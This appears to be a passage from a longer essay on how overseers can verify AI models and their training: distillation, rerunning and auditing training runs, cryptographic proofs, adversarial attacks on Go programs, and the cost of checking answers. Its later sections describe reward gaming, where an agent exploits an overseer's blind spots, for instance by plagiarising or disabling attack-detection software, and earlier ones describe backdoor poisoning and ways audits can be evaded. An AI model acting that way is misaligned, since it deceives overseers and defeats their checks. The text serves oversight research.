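Distillation avoids most of these costs. A developer asks the finished model many questions, records the answers, and trains a second model to reproduce them. Denain and Wu report Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude this way. This may be one reason MiniMax spent a larger share of its budget on final training runs than OpenAI did, since a company that can copy what works needs fewer experiments. But the evidence for this explanation is weak, because Z.ai was also behind the frontier and its share was close to OpenAI's.

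The model in the first section's worked example has a hundred billion parameters and took 6×10²⁴ FLOP to train. Generating 13 million answers of 1,000 tokens each with it takes 2.6×10²¹ FLOP, and training a copy of the same size on those 13 billion tokens takes another 7.8×10²¹. The total is less than a five-hundredth of the original training compute. In practice, the copy would start from a model already trained on ordinary text, and the total doesn't include the compute for that earlier training.

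Distillation is a cheap way for a company to get a product, but it takes its conclusions from the model under examination instead of re-deriving them from the original evidence. If the model wrongly answers that a drug is safe in pregnancy, a good copy will repeat the mistake, so their agreement is no evidence that the drug is safe. The copy can also pick up habits that nobody can see in the recorded answers, as the experiment with owls and lists of numbers showed.

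An overseer might even distil a model by accident, by training on web text that includes the model's output. Denain and Wu note that GLM-5, one of Z.ai's models, often identifies itself as Claude. They consider this only weak evidence of deliberate distillation, because the web now contains a lot of text written by AI models. To rerun the training independently, the overseer would need text from before the model's release, or a reliable way to remove the model's output from newer text. Web archives make the older text partly available, but using only that text would leave out whatever people have published since.

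### Why these figures are upper limits

Every figure in this section is based on a method that somebody has used or could use now. A more efficient method may exist, and the history of computer Go suggests that large savings can go unnoticed for a while. When Facebook finished ELF OpenGo, 74 GPU-years looked like a reasonable amount of computation for that level of play. KataGo then surpassed that level with a fiftieth of the computation, using the same type of GPU.

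Ruling out a method that uses less computation would require a proof that every possible method takes at least a certain number of steps. Nobody has such a proof for training a useful language model. Complexity theorists can seldom prove large minimums outright, so they usually assume something unproven about one problem and show what would follow for others.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was one of the most popular of these assumptions. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination can take 2ⁿ attempts. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. Researchers then argued that many other problems were hard by showing that a fast solution to any of them would solve 3-SAT faster than the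 hypothesis allows.

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The results that depended on the hypothesis are no longer supported. The other problems may still be hard, and an algorithm can run in less than exponential time and still be too slow to use. P versus NP, the larger question of whether problems like 3-SAT have efficient solutions, remains open.

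The hypothesis was about the worst cases of a problem as the problem grows. It never set a minimum price for training a particular model on a particular collection of text, so refuting it does not make training any cheaper. But it was a widely trusted reason for believing that certain computations have no shortcut, and it was false. An overseer should be at least as cautious about assuming that nobody can retrain a model for much less than its developer spent.

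Only a tiny fraction of the computation used in training is reasonably certain to be necessary. To reproduce the weights in the original text's worked example, a program would presumably have to read all ten trillion tokens at least once, since changing any of them could change the result. That takes about 10¹³ steps. The usual training method takes 600 billion times as many, and nobody has proved that the extra steps are necessary.

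## What repeating or auditing a training run shows

An overseer can check a developer's account of a training run by repeating it, though a second frontier run may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If she starts from the declared data, code and random seed and ends with exactly the same weights, she knows that those inputs are enough to produce the model, without any secret ratings or hidden backdoor examples. The match establishes the model's provenance, but it doesn't show that the model's conclusions are true. If the declared data include a fabricated drug trial, the second run will learn from it just as the first did.

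### Why the same program can produce different weights

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU splits each large sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU split it differently. The resulting rounding differences are tiny at first, but they grow because each training step starts from the weights the last one produced.

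Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same networks on three types of NVIDIA GPU. They used the same software and seed, with settings that force deterministic operations. Repeated runs on one type of GPU matched exactly, but runs on different types produced different weights. An overseer whose rerun doesn't match can't tell from the mismatch alone whether the developer cheated or used different hardware.

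### Recomputing part of a run

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a cheaper audit in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The trainer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intervals during training, and logs the data and settings used between them. The auditor loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares her result with the saved weights. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition that a valid log must meet at every step:

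d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here θᵢ is a checkpoint, xᵢ is the data used after it, g is the training rule, d measures the distance between two sets of weights, and ε is the tolerance. The auditor tests only some of the steps to save computation.

Suppose the first section's run on ten trillion tokens saved a checkpoint after every billion tokens, dividing the run into 10,000 segments. The weights alone would take up 2 petabytes, at 200 gigabytes per checkpoint. The auditor picks 100 segments at random and recomputes them, which takes 1% as much computation as a full rerun. If the developer tampered with a fraction f of the segments, and recomputing a tampered segment always exposes it, the auditor's chance of catching at least one is about 1 − (1 − f)¹⁰⁰.

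| Segments tampered with, out of 10,000 | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 500 | 99.4% |

This audit would almost certainly catch a developer that skipped a twentieth of the training, but it would probably miss a backdoor. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. That many documents would easily fit into one segment, and the auditor would have to recompute 95% of the run to have a 95% chance of finding a single altered segment. The developer must also give the auditor fingerprints of all the checkpoints before she chooses which segments to recompute, or the developer could repair those segments afterwards.

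The tolerance is another weakness. It has to be wide enough to allow for differences between GPUs, and a single distance summarizes billions of weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that different checkpoints may therefore pass, so reproducing a logged computation shows only that it is plausible. Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers got false logs past the check.

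Their own method removes the need for a tolerance. The trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits. Hardware differences affect only the last few digits, so rounding usually erases them. Rounding doesn't erase them when the results from two GPUs are on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, 2.4999 and 2.5001 round to the whole numbers 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor copies those choices. In the experiments, the auditor had to correct about 20 to 25 values per training step, fewer than one in ten million of those logged.

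Because honest runs now match exactly, the two sides can compare short hashes of their checkpoints. If the hashes differ, a binary search finds the first disagreement in about 14 comparisons for 10,000 checkpoints. A judge then needs to rerun only one segment to see who is right.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier with 23 million weights and on fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. It increased the trainer's time by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 and the auditor's by 1.3 to 1.7. The rounding log is a serious obstacle for larger models. For GPT-2, it took up 18 megabytes per 512-token step, or about 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, ten trillion tokens would need 350 petabytes, and a larger model would need more per token. However, nearly all of the log is unnecessary, and with coarser rounding the auditor needed no corrections. Srivastava and colleagues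 had also not yet adapted the method to training spread across many machines, which a frontier run requires.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

Both audits require the developer to show someone the data and the weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. The developer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the data and weights without revealing them, and then proves that the training step was carried out correctly on those values.

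Xia, Xu and Wang explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) why such proofs are quick to check. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of long sums. A technique called sumcheck lets an auditor check a claimed sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, or about 30 rounds for a billion terms. In each round the auditor sends a random number and the developer has to answer consistently, which is almost impossible if the claimed total is false.

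Producing the proof takes far more computing resources. Many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long, while AI chips are built for 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and the proof has to cover every intermediate value in the computation. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion parameters, the prover allocated about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, processing one layer at a time.

*VeriLoRA* (2025) reports proofs for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but only for low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. One step on a single training example took 122 to 249 seconds to prove, plus 156 to 554 seconds to prepare the commitments. Checking the proof took less than 4 seconds. Xia and colleagues say that proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. If the same overhead applied to a complete training run,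 the developer could repeat the run about a thousand times in the time needed to prove it once.

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call proofs of full training "prohibitively expensive" for transformers, so they have the developer prove the finished model's score on test passages instead. The developer first commits to the weights, and the auditor then chooses the passages. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long training took. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a passage of 512 tokens, the proof took 131 seconds, although that figure covers only the main operations. The proof contains no evidence about the training data, so it would be just as valid if the developer had trained the model on stolen conversations.

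| Method | Reported cost | Largest model tested | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-of-Learning* | Stored checkpoints, plus recomputing the sampled steps | Image classifier, about 23 million weights | Data and weights |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 1.2 to 1.4 times the trainer's time, 1.3 to 1.7 times the auditor's | GPT-2, 117 million (fine-tuning) | Data and weights |
| Kaizen, a 2024 proof of full training | About 15 minutes per step | Image classifier, 10 million | A proof |
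| *VeriLoRA* | About 1,000 times the step | 13 billion (low-rank fine-tuning) | A proof |
| Liang and colleagues | 131 seconds per test passage | 13 billion (no training step) | A proof and a score |

If proofs of training became practical, they could also settle disputes about secret training data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer first proves that a committed dataset produced the committed weights, then answers auditors' questions about both. In the dispute over the ART enzymes, Anthropic could in principle have proved that the Copenhagen team's nickname for them appears nowhere in the training data, without showing anyone the data. But such a proof would expose the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the public program for checking the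 proof essentially contains that procedure.

### Go programs that share a mistake

The Go program KataGo has a weakness that no audit of its training would have revealed. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker trained solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker won over 97% of games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering the game into a rare kind of position that KataGo misjudges. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it loses.

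Go programs from other teams make the same mistake. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero, an open-source program, and 3.5% against Facebook's ELF OpenGo. These rates probably understate how much the programs share the weakness, because the attacker chose its moves expecting KataGo's replies. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the attacker's games and beat Leela Zero with it. Other people have since used it against ELF OpenGo and two more programs.

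The programs had different developers, random seeds and self-play games. An overseer who checked KataGo's judgement of such a position against Leela Zero's might well have seen them agree when both were wrong. The rules of Go determine the right answer, so she would have had all the information she needed.

One possible cause was the convolutional network these programs use, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) by training a transformer through self-play. The original attacker still won 2.5% of games against it, and a version of the attacker with extra training won 78%. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program whose opponents all share its habits may never have to correct them. They can't rule out a more general problem with deep learning.

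KataGo's training has included examples of the troublesome positions since December 2022. This stopped the original attacker almost completely, but not newly trained ones.

| Defended program | Simulations per move | Best new attacker's win rate using the same weakness |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

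Another attacker found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version and won 91% of games, though KataGo ran only 512 simulations per move. The defences still made attacks harder. One new attacker beat the program in the last row 81% of the time at 512 simulations per move but only 4% at 4,096.

More recently, KataGo's creator, David Wu, said in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved. The network learned rules of thumb that work in ordinary positions but fail in rare ones, and there are too many rare combinations to cover with examples. Changing the architecture may help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers resisted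 the original attacker better than a purely convolutional one.

### What agreement between two runs is worth

Suppose two models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%, so an answer they agree on is wrong about 1.2% of the time. Now suppose that half of each model's mistakes are on questions that both always get wrong, and that the other half are unrelated. An agreed answer is then wrong about 5.8% of the time. Training more such models and taking a majority vote could bring the error rate close to 5%, but not below it. To measure the shared mistakes, the overseer needs questions whose answers she already knows, because counting how often the models agree isn't enough.

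Rerunning training with a new seed is a good test for mistakes that arise by chance, such as those that depend on the order of the training examples, but a poor one for mistakes that come from the training method. For example, retraining KataGo would probably have reproduced the weakness that an attacker exposed using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training.

If the training data caused an error, even a completely different method may repeat it. For example, AlphaFold 3 wrongly predicts a closed shape for cereblon when no drug is present, and another model trained on the same archive could easily do the same. Measuring the protein's shape without the drug is a better test. New data are harder to find for language models, because two developers who crawl the web separately will collect many of the same pages, and many of the remaining pages repeat the same claims. If both developers'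 models give the answer that a drug is safe, records from patients who appear in neither collection would be better evidence than a third model's answer.

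## What it costs to check one answer

Retraining gives an overseer a second model, but she may only want to know whether a particular answer is right. If she asks whether two drugs are safe together, being able to rebuild the model does not help her patient. On this view, the relevant cost is the cost of checking the answers she will act on, which ranges from a fraction of a cent to more than the cost of training.

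A model's average score can't replace checking an individual answer. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student who asks a model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The model scores 90% on algebra tests, but he can't tell from that score whether 42 is correct.

### Mates, proofs and matrix products

The easiest answers to check come with a certificate. For a forced mate in chess, the certificate is a list of the winner's moves against every possible defence. If the defender has b legal replies each time, a mate in n moves has bⁿ⁻¹ lines. A mate in three with 30 replies each time has 900 lines, which a program can check against the rules in well under a second. A mate in ten has at most 512 lines if the defender never has more than two replies, but about 2×10¹³ if there are always 30, which makes the certificate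 too long to read.

A machine-checked proof is a certificate for a theorem. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so it doesn't matter who or what found the proof. The overseer still has to read the theorem's statement, because a valid proof of the wrong statement is useless to her. Checking a proof written in ordinary language is less reliable. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that AI models don't always reach the same verdict when they grade the same proof several times.

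Some fast checks have a small, known chance of error. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a standard test of whether multiplying two n × n tables of zeros and ones, A and B, gives a third table, C. The overseer picks a random column v of zeros and ones and compares A(Bv) with Cv. If C is wrong, each test misses the mistake at most half the time, so the chance that twenty tests all miss it is at most about one in a million. With n = 10,000, ordinary multiplication takes about 2×10¹² operations and the twenty tests take 1.2×10¹⁰.

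That guarantee applies to every wrong C. A language model used as a judge has no similar guarantee, because it may give wrong verdicts with high confidence on a whole group of questions even if its scores are accurate on average. Discarding its low-confidence verdicts would not remove those errors.

### Predicted protein structures

AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which takes no extra work to get. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with structures measured using X-rays.

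| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error in position | Share of positions wrong by more than 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 ångströms | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 ångströms | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 ångströms | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 ångströms | 77% |

The confidence scores are useful, but one in ten positions in the highest confidence band is still badly wrong. Some disagreement is normal. When two laboratories crystallize the same protein in different ways, the positions they get differ by a median of 0.3 ångströms. Terwilliger and colleagues also looked at side chains, the parts of amino acids that stick out from the backbone. Among those that AlphaFold predicted with at least moderate confidence, 20% differed from the measured structure, and 7% clearly contradicted the X-ray data. Between two crystals of the same protein, the figures were 6% and 2%.

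Whether such errors matter depends on what the overseer wants to do. An error of 1.1 ångströms hardly affects a comparison of distantly related proteins, but a chemist fitting a drug into a pocket needs the side chains to be right, and for that she needs a measurement. RCSB PDB's *Impact*, from the archive's US operator, assumes an average of $100,000 per structure. Half a year of laboratory work at $50,000 a year would cost a quarter of that. At $100,000 each, measuring all 200 million proteins with available AlphaFold predictions would cost $20 trillion.

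A single measurement costs about three times as much as the $34,000 training run for AlphaFold 2, but it adds an observation that a retrained network would lack.

AlphaFold has made its own predictions easier to check. X-ray experiments record how strongly a crystal scatters the rays but not their phases, and researchers need both to work out the structure. They can recover the phases from a good guess at the structure. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, AlphaFold's predictions have worked as guesses even where every related structure in the archive had failed.

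Starting from the prediction could make the check circular, but Terwilliger and colleagues' work suggests that this risk is limited. They used AlphaFold predictions to help turn the X-ray data into maps of the protein, and many of the predicted side chains still did not match the maps. In one example they describe in detail, the map instead matched the side chains in the archive's structure, which had not been used to make the map.

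### Factual claims

To check a date or a quotation, the overseer has to find a source, which usually takes a few minutes. One source may not be enough. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies* (2025) estimates that at least 3.3% of the facts in the English Wikipedia contradict something else in it. In a dataset for testing fact-checking programs, other passages in Wikipedia contradicted 7.3% of the claims marked as supported.

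Models often produce long documents, and people check only part of them. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) gives the example of a document with 40 claims, two of them false, and a reader who checks five at random. The chance of missing both false claims is (35 × 34) ÷ (40 × 39), or 76%. If half of all such documents contain two false claims and the rest contain none, a document that passes the check has a 57% chance of containing no false claims, up from 50%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim, the reader would have to check 31 of the 40.

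A conclusion that no one has drawn yet takes more work to check. For Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis, a reader would have to check each link in the articles and judge whether the inference was reasonable. Even then, these checks could only justify a trial.

### Positional judgements and forecasts

No short proof can confirm a chess engine's evaluation that White stands slightly better. A proof that White can at least draw would have to cover every reply by Black until the end of the game, which is about 10⁵⁹ lines if the game lasts 40 moves and Black has 30 replies to each. The overseer can run another engine or have the engines play the position out, but this only gives her more estimates. Agreement between estimates can be weak evidence because engines can share a weakness, as KataGo and other Go programs did.

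An interactive proof, in which the overseer questions a prover and checks the answers, can sometimes replace a certificate that is too long to read. In theory, such proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But the prover must be able to work out the true answer, and no program can do that for most chess positions with many pieces.

Forecasts are also hard to check because the right answer becomes known only in the future, as Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Even then, a single outcome proves little, because an event with a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten. As with the biased coins in the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, reliably telling 70% from 80% takes more than a hundred outcomes.

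Paleka and colleagues look for contradictions between a model's forecasts that can be spotted immediately. If a model gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and a 55% chance of not winning, at least one forecast is wrong. Models with fewer contradictions tended to make more accurate forecasts. But a consistent model can still be wrong, since all its forecasts may rest on the same false assumption.

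### How many answers justify retraining

Suppose the overseer has q answers to check at v dollars each, and training an equivalent model would cost T. Checking is cheaper as long as

q × v < T

If T is $500 million and v is $50, the break-even point is 10 million answers. OpenAI's final runs of 2024 cost about $500 million, and $50 might pay for an hour of a specialist's time. The table gives the break-even point for other prices. Only the price for protein structures comes from a published estimate, and the others are round assumptions.

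| Check | Cost per answer | Answers she could check for $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Running a proof checker | $0.01 | 50 billion |
| Finding a source | $5 | 100 million |
| Specialist's review | $50 | 10 million |
| Measuring a protein structure | $100,000 | 5,000 |

A hospital that relied on 1,000 answers a day would take 27 years to use 10 million answers. In July 2025, ChatGPT's users were sending 10 million messages every six minutes. Checking every answer is therefore realistic for many organizations that use a model, but not for a regulator responsible for everything the model writes.

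The formula is also generous to retraining, because it treats the two as equally informative, although a retrained model may repeat the original's mistake.

### Checking a random sample

An overseer with too many answers to check can estimate the error rate from a random sample. If a fraction p of all answers are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen answers are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is just under 5%. So if she checks 3,000 answers and finds no errors, she can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. At $50 each, the checks cost $150,000. In general, she needs about 3/p checks without an error to show that the rate is below p. If she finds one error, she needs about 4,700 checks in total to support the same 0.1% limit.

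An error rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 wrong answers in 10 million, and a sample is unlikely to include much rarer errors. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is wrong and each mistake costs $10 million. A million answers would then lead to about $100 million in losses, yet 3,000 checks would have only a 3% chance of finding even one error. To show that the rate is below one in a million, she would need 3 million checks, at a cost of $150 million.

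The estimate also applies only to questions like those in the sample. A random sample of positions from ordinary Go games would probably have contained none of the rare positions that KataGo misjudged, but an attacker reached them in nearly every game against it. A backdoor that needs a secret password would be even harder to find by sampling. The overseer should also choose her questions after the developer has stopped changing the model, because otherwise the developer could train the model on them.

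The calculation assumes that she recognizes every error she sees. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that most research on verifying models' answers either makes this assumption or uses the checks only for training. If she misses half the errors at random, she needs 6,000 checks instead of 3,000. If she always misses a certain kind of error, more checks won't help her find it.

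The model's owner can do much of the grading without the auditor having to trust it. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) analyzes this arrangement. To measure an error rate to within one percentage point, an auditor working alone must grade roughly 1/0.01² = 10,000 answers. Instead, she could have the owner grade them all and regrade 300 at random herself. If the owner shifted the error rate by a full percentage point, at least 100 of the 10,000 grades must be false, and she has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. At $50 per answer, her cost falls from $500,000 to $15,000.

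She still has to collect about 10,000 fresh questions herself. Couteau and colleagues proved that no help from the owner can reduce that number substantially unless the error rate is close to 0% or 100%. Their method also fails when grading is a matter of opinion, because it works only if the difference she wants to detect is more than twice the average disagreement between her grades and the owner's. If they agreed on 73% of answers, as two of InstructGPT's raters did on their comparisons, she could detect only differences of more than 54 percentage points.

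### Verifying that a learned rule is nearly the best

*Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) describes a seller who wants $1,000,000 for a model that is 80% accurate. The buyer can confirm the 80% with a modest number of new examples. It is much harder to find out whether a better-trained model of the same type would have been 95% accurate.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, asked when a buyer can confirm this with less data than learning would take. A rule here assigns a label, 0 or 1, to every input. Let L(h) be the probability that a rule h gives a random example the wrong label, and L(H) the lowest error rate of any rule in a class H. The verifier wants a rule with

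L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε

If the prover is honest, she should get such a rule with high probability. A dishonest prover, even with unlimited computing power, should have only a small chance of getting her to accept a worse one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this PAC verification, after the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning. It concerns how good the rule is, unlike a proof of training.

If the verifier already knows that some rule in H is almost perfect, the problem is easy, because she only has to test the proposed rule on about 1/ε² examples, however complicated the class is. Learning takes more examples as the class's VC dimension d grows, where d is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. If the verifier doesn't know that H contains an almost perfect rule, she has to find out how low L(H) is, which is the difficult part.

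**A class that is easier to verify than to learn.** For every d, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class with VC dimension d for which a verifier can confirm that a rule's error rate is at most 2L(H) + ε using only about √d random labelled examples. This count ignores logarithmic factors and assumes a fixed accuracy. Learning a rule that good takes about d examples. For d = 1,000,000, still ignoring those factors, verifying takes about a thousand examples and learning takes about a million.

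The simplest version of the method uses a blood test and rules of the form "ill if the reading is above some cut-off". Suppose 10% of all patients are ill with readings below 40, and another 10% are healthy with readings above 60. A cut-off low enough to catch any patient in the first group misclassifies everyone in the second, and any higher cut-off misses the whole first group, so every rule of this form is wrong for at least 10% of patients. If the prover points out the two groups, the verifier can confirm their sizes from a small sample. She then knows that a rule with a 12% error rate is within two percentage points of the best.

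The class in the theorem has d separate cut-offs, one for each part of the range, so the prover sends d such pairs of groups. The verifier tests whether the prover's whole list of group sizes matches the data, which takes about √d examples. Measuring each group separately would take at least about d.

**Classes that are no easier to verify than to learn.** Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed classes that take about d examples to learn and, up to a logarithmic factor, about d random examples to verify. This holds however much the prover knows, but the proof covers only protocols in which the verifier's final rule must belong to the class. In the hard case, the correct label is always 1, and every rule mislabels exactly half of the possible inputs. The best rule is the one whose mislabeled inputs occur least often. To recognize it, the verifier has to learn so much about how often the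 inputs occur that the prover's help barely reduces the number of examples she needs.

*PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2026) proved that the saving is never more than quadratic. For every class, the verifier needs at least about √d/ε² random examples, even if the prover knows everything about the data. The paper also gave a protocol for rules that answer "yes" inside d intervals and "no" elsewhere, in which the number of examples the verifier needs grows with √d, matching this limit. The protocol removes the factor of 2 from the guarantee, but its honest prover uses a number of examples that grows with d², more than learning alone would take.

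These results don't establish how many examples it takes to check a language model. If the model's VC dimension equalled its 100 billion weights, learning to within ε = 0.01 could take about 10¹¹/0.01² = 10¹⁵ examples in the worst case, a hundred times the ten trillion tokens in the first section's example. Real text is evidently much easier to learn from than the worst case, but nobody knows how much easier it is to check a model trained on it.

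Mutreja and Shafer also propose a more practical standard, under which the verifier confirms that a rule is about as good as the one a particular algorithm would have produced. An overseer could then compare a model with what a published recipe should achieve. So far, they have protocols only for certain statistical algorithms, not for training large neural networks.

### Two competing provers

A second prover can reduce the verifier's costs much further. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) uses AlphaFold as an example of a model that is expensive to test. Suppose a researcher is choosing between two such models, and each has a backer who can run experiments. She picks 1,000 proteins, and both backers report the measured structures. If their reports differ, she measures one disputed protein herself and then uses all the reports from the backer who was right. If each measurement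 costs $100,000, she spends at most that much instead of $100 million.

The method requires one of the backers to be honest, and somebody still has to run the other experiments. It also identifies only the better of two models, and both could be poor. Canetti and colleagues can guarantee a nearly optimal choice when both models are very accurate, but in general the backers may need an exponential amount of computation.

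### Models that prove their own answers

PAC verification and refereed learning concern a model's average performance, so they don't help the student check the answer 42. Amit and colleagues train models to prove each answer as they give it. Somebody first writes a checking program for one type of question and shows that no prover can make it accept a wrong answer with probability above some small number s. If a model convinces the checker on a fraction β of random questions, at least a fraction β − s of its answers are right. More importantly, the user learns which answers to trust, because the checker judges each one separately.

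Their example is the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others exactly. For 240 and 46 it is 2, and the certificate is the equation

47 × 46 − 9 × 240 = 2

Since 47 × 46 − 9 × 240 = 2, any number that divides both 46 and 240 must also divide 2. Because 2 divides both, it is their greatest common divisor. In the experiments, a small model trained only to answer was right 99.8% of the time. A model that also learned from examples of proofs got 98.8% of its answers right but proved only 60.3%. When the examples included intermediate steps, it proved 96.7%.

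Programs that write proofs for Lean use the same approach, which works only where someone can define a right answer precisely and check an answer with less computation than it takes to find one. Nobody can write such a checker for whether a drug is safe in pregnancy.

### Answers that depend on the whole training set

Some answers depend on more evidence than the overseer can read, though a sample may be enough. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies how to check a conclusion drawn from a large dataset, such as the web, with only a few look-ups. It calls a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the look-ups are wrong. For robust computations, a prover with realistic computing power can convince a verifier who makes only about 1/ε look-ups. For example, if 60% of a million patient records favour a drug, the conclusion that most records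 favour it would survive errors in 1% of them, so a few hundred look-ups should be enough.

Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol works for every computation. If the result depends on every look-up being right, the verifier may have to repeat them all. For example, whether the number of favourable records is odd or even can depend on any single record. A follow-up paper, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), also covers only robust computations.

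An overseer of a language model can face a problem similar to checking whether a count is odd when the evidence is thin and scattered. For example, a model might learn from 60,000 remarks across the web that two drugs taken together cause fainting. Ten trillion tokens contain roughly 400 billion sentences, so only about one in seven million would be relevant, and a random sample would find almost none. If the developer could list the 60,000 remarks, she could read them in about 170 hours at ten seconds each. But the list wouldn't show how many other remarks point the other way. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also argued that hints of this kind may not be enough.

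To find the contrary evidence, she would have to search the whole training set, and a keyword search would miss remarks phrased in unexpected words. Having the model read all that text takes a third of the computation used to train it, so three questions that each needed a separate reading would take as much as training did. She could reduce the computation by asking many questions in one reading, or by using a model a hundredth of the size, which needs a hundredth of the computation but might overlook more.

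Even if she had every relevant remark, she would have to decide how much weight to give each one. That depends on who writes about side effects, how often people blame the wrong drug, and how many people had no symptoms and wrote nothing. A model learns such things from the rest of its training text, so checking that it drew the best conclusion from the text could mean repeating much of the training. If she only wants to know whether the drugs cause fainting, she may be able to find out from a clinical trial with far less work.

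## Whether an overseer can learn what the model learned

An overseer who knew everything a model had learned could judge its answers herself, without training a second model or paying a specialist to review each one. Alignment researchers disagree about how she could acquire that knowledge. Having the training data or the finished weights may not be enough.

### Dai's question and Christiano's answer

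The argument grew out of a problem that Paul Christiano calls informed oversight. Suppose a developer trains an AI agent by rewarding the actions that an overseer rates highly. Arbital's *Informed oversight* formalizes this as an overseer B who cares about a quantity U and gives the agent A a reward B(y) for each action y. This works if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which means roughly that A can't predict how the estimate will be wrong. If A can predict that, it gets more reward by choosing actions that B overrates, even if B is more intelligent. Christiano's early example was plagiarism. An agent asked for an original picture could copy an obscure one, and the overseer might have to search through millions of pictures to find the source, which the agent already knows.

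In a later example, about computer security, a person rewards an agent whenever she seems to have escaped attack. Training then favours any action that makes her appear safe to herself, including disabling the software that detects attacks. Even if she sees every byte the agent receives, she may not recognize what its action does.

In an online discussion in about 2019, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI safety, asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action she didn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, so an agent that avoided them all would lose out to agents that didn't. If she approved such actions because they had worked before, the original problem would return, since an action can look successful when it isn't. Asking the agent for an explanation might not help, because it may have learned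 something through complicated regularities in its training data that no hint can convey.

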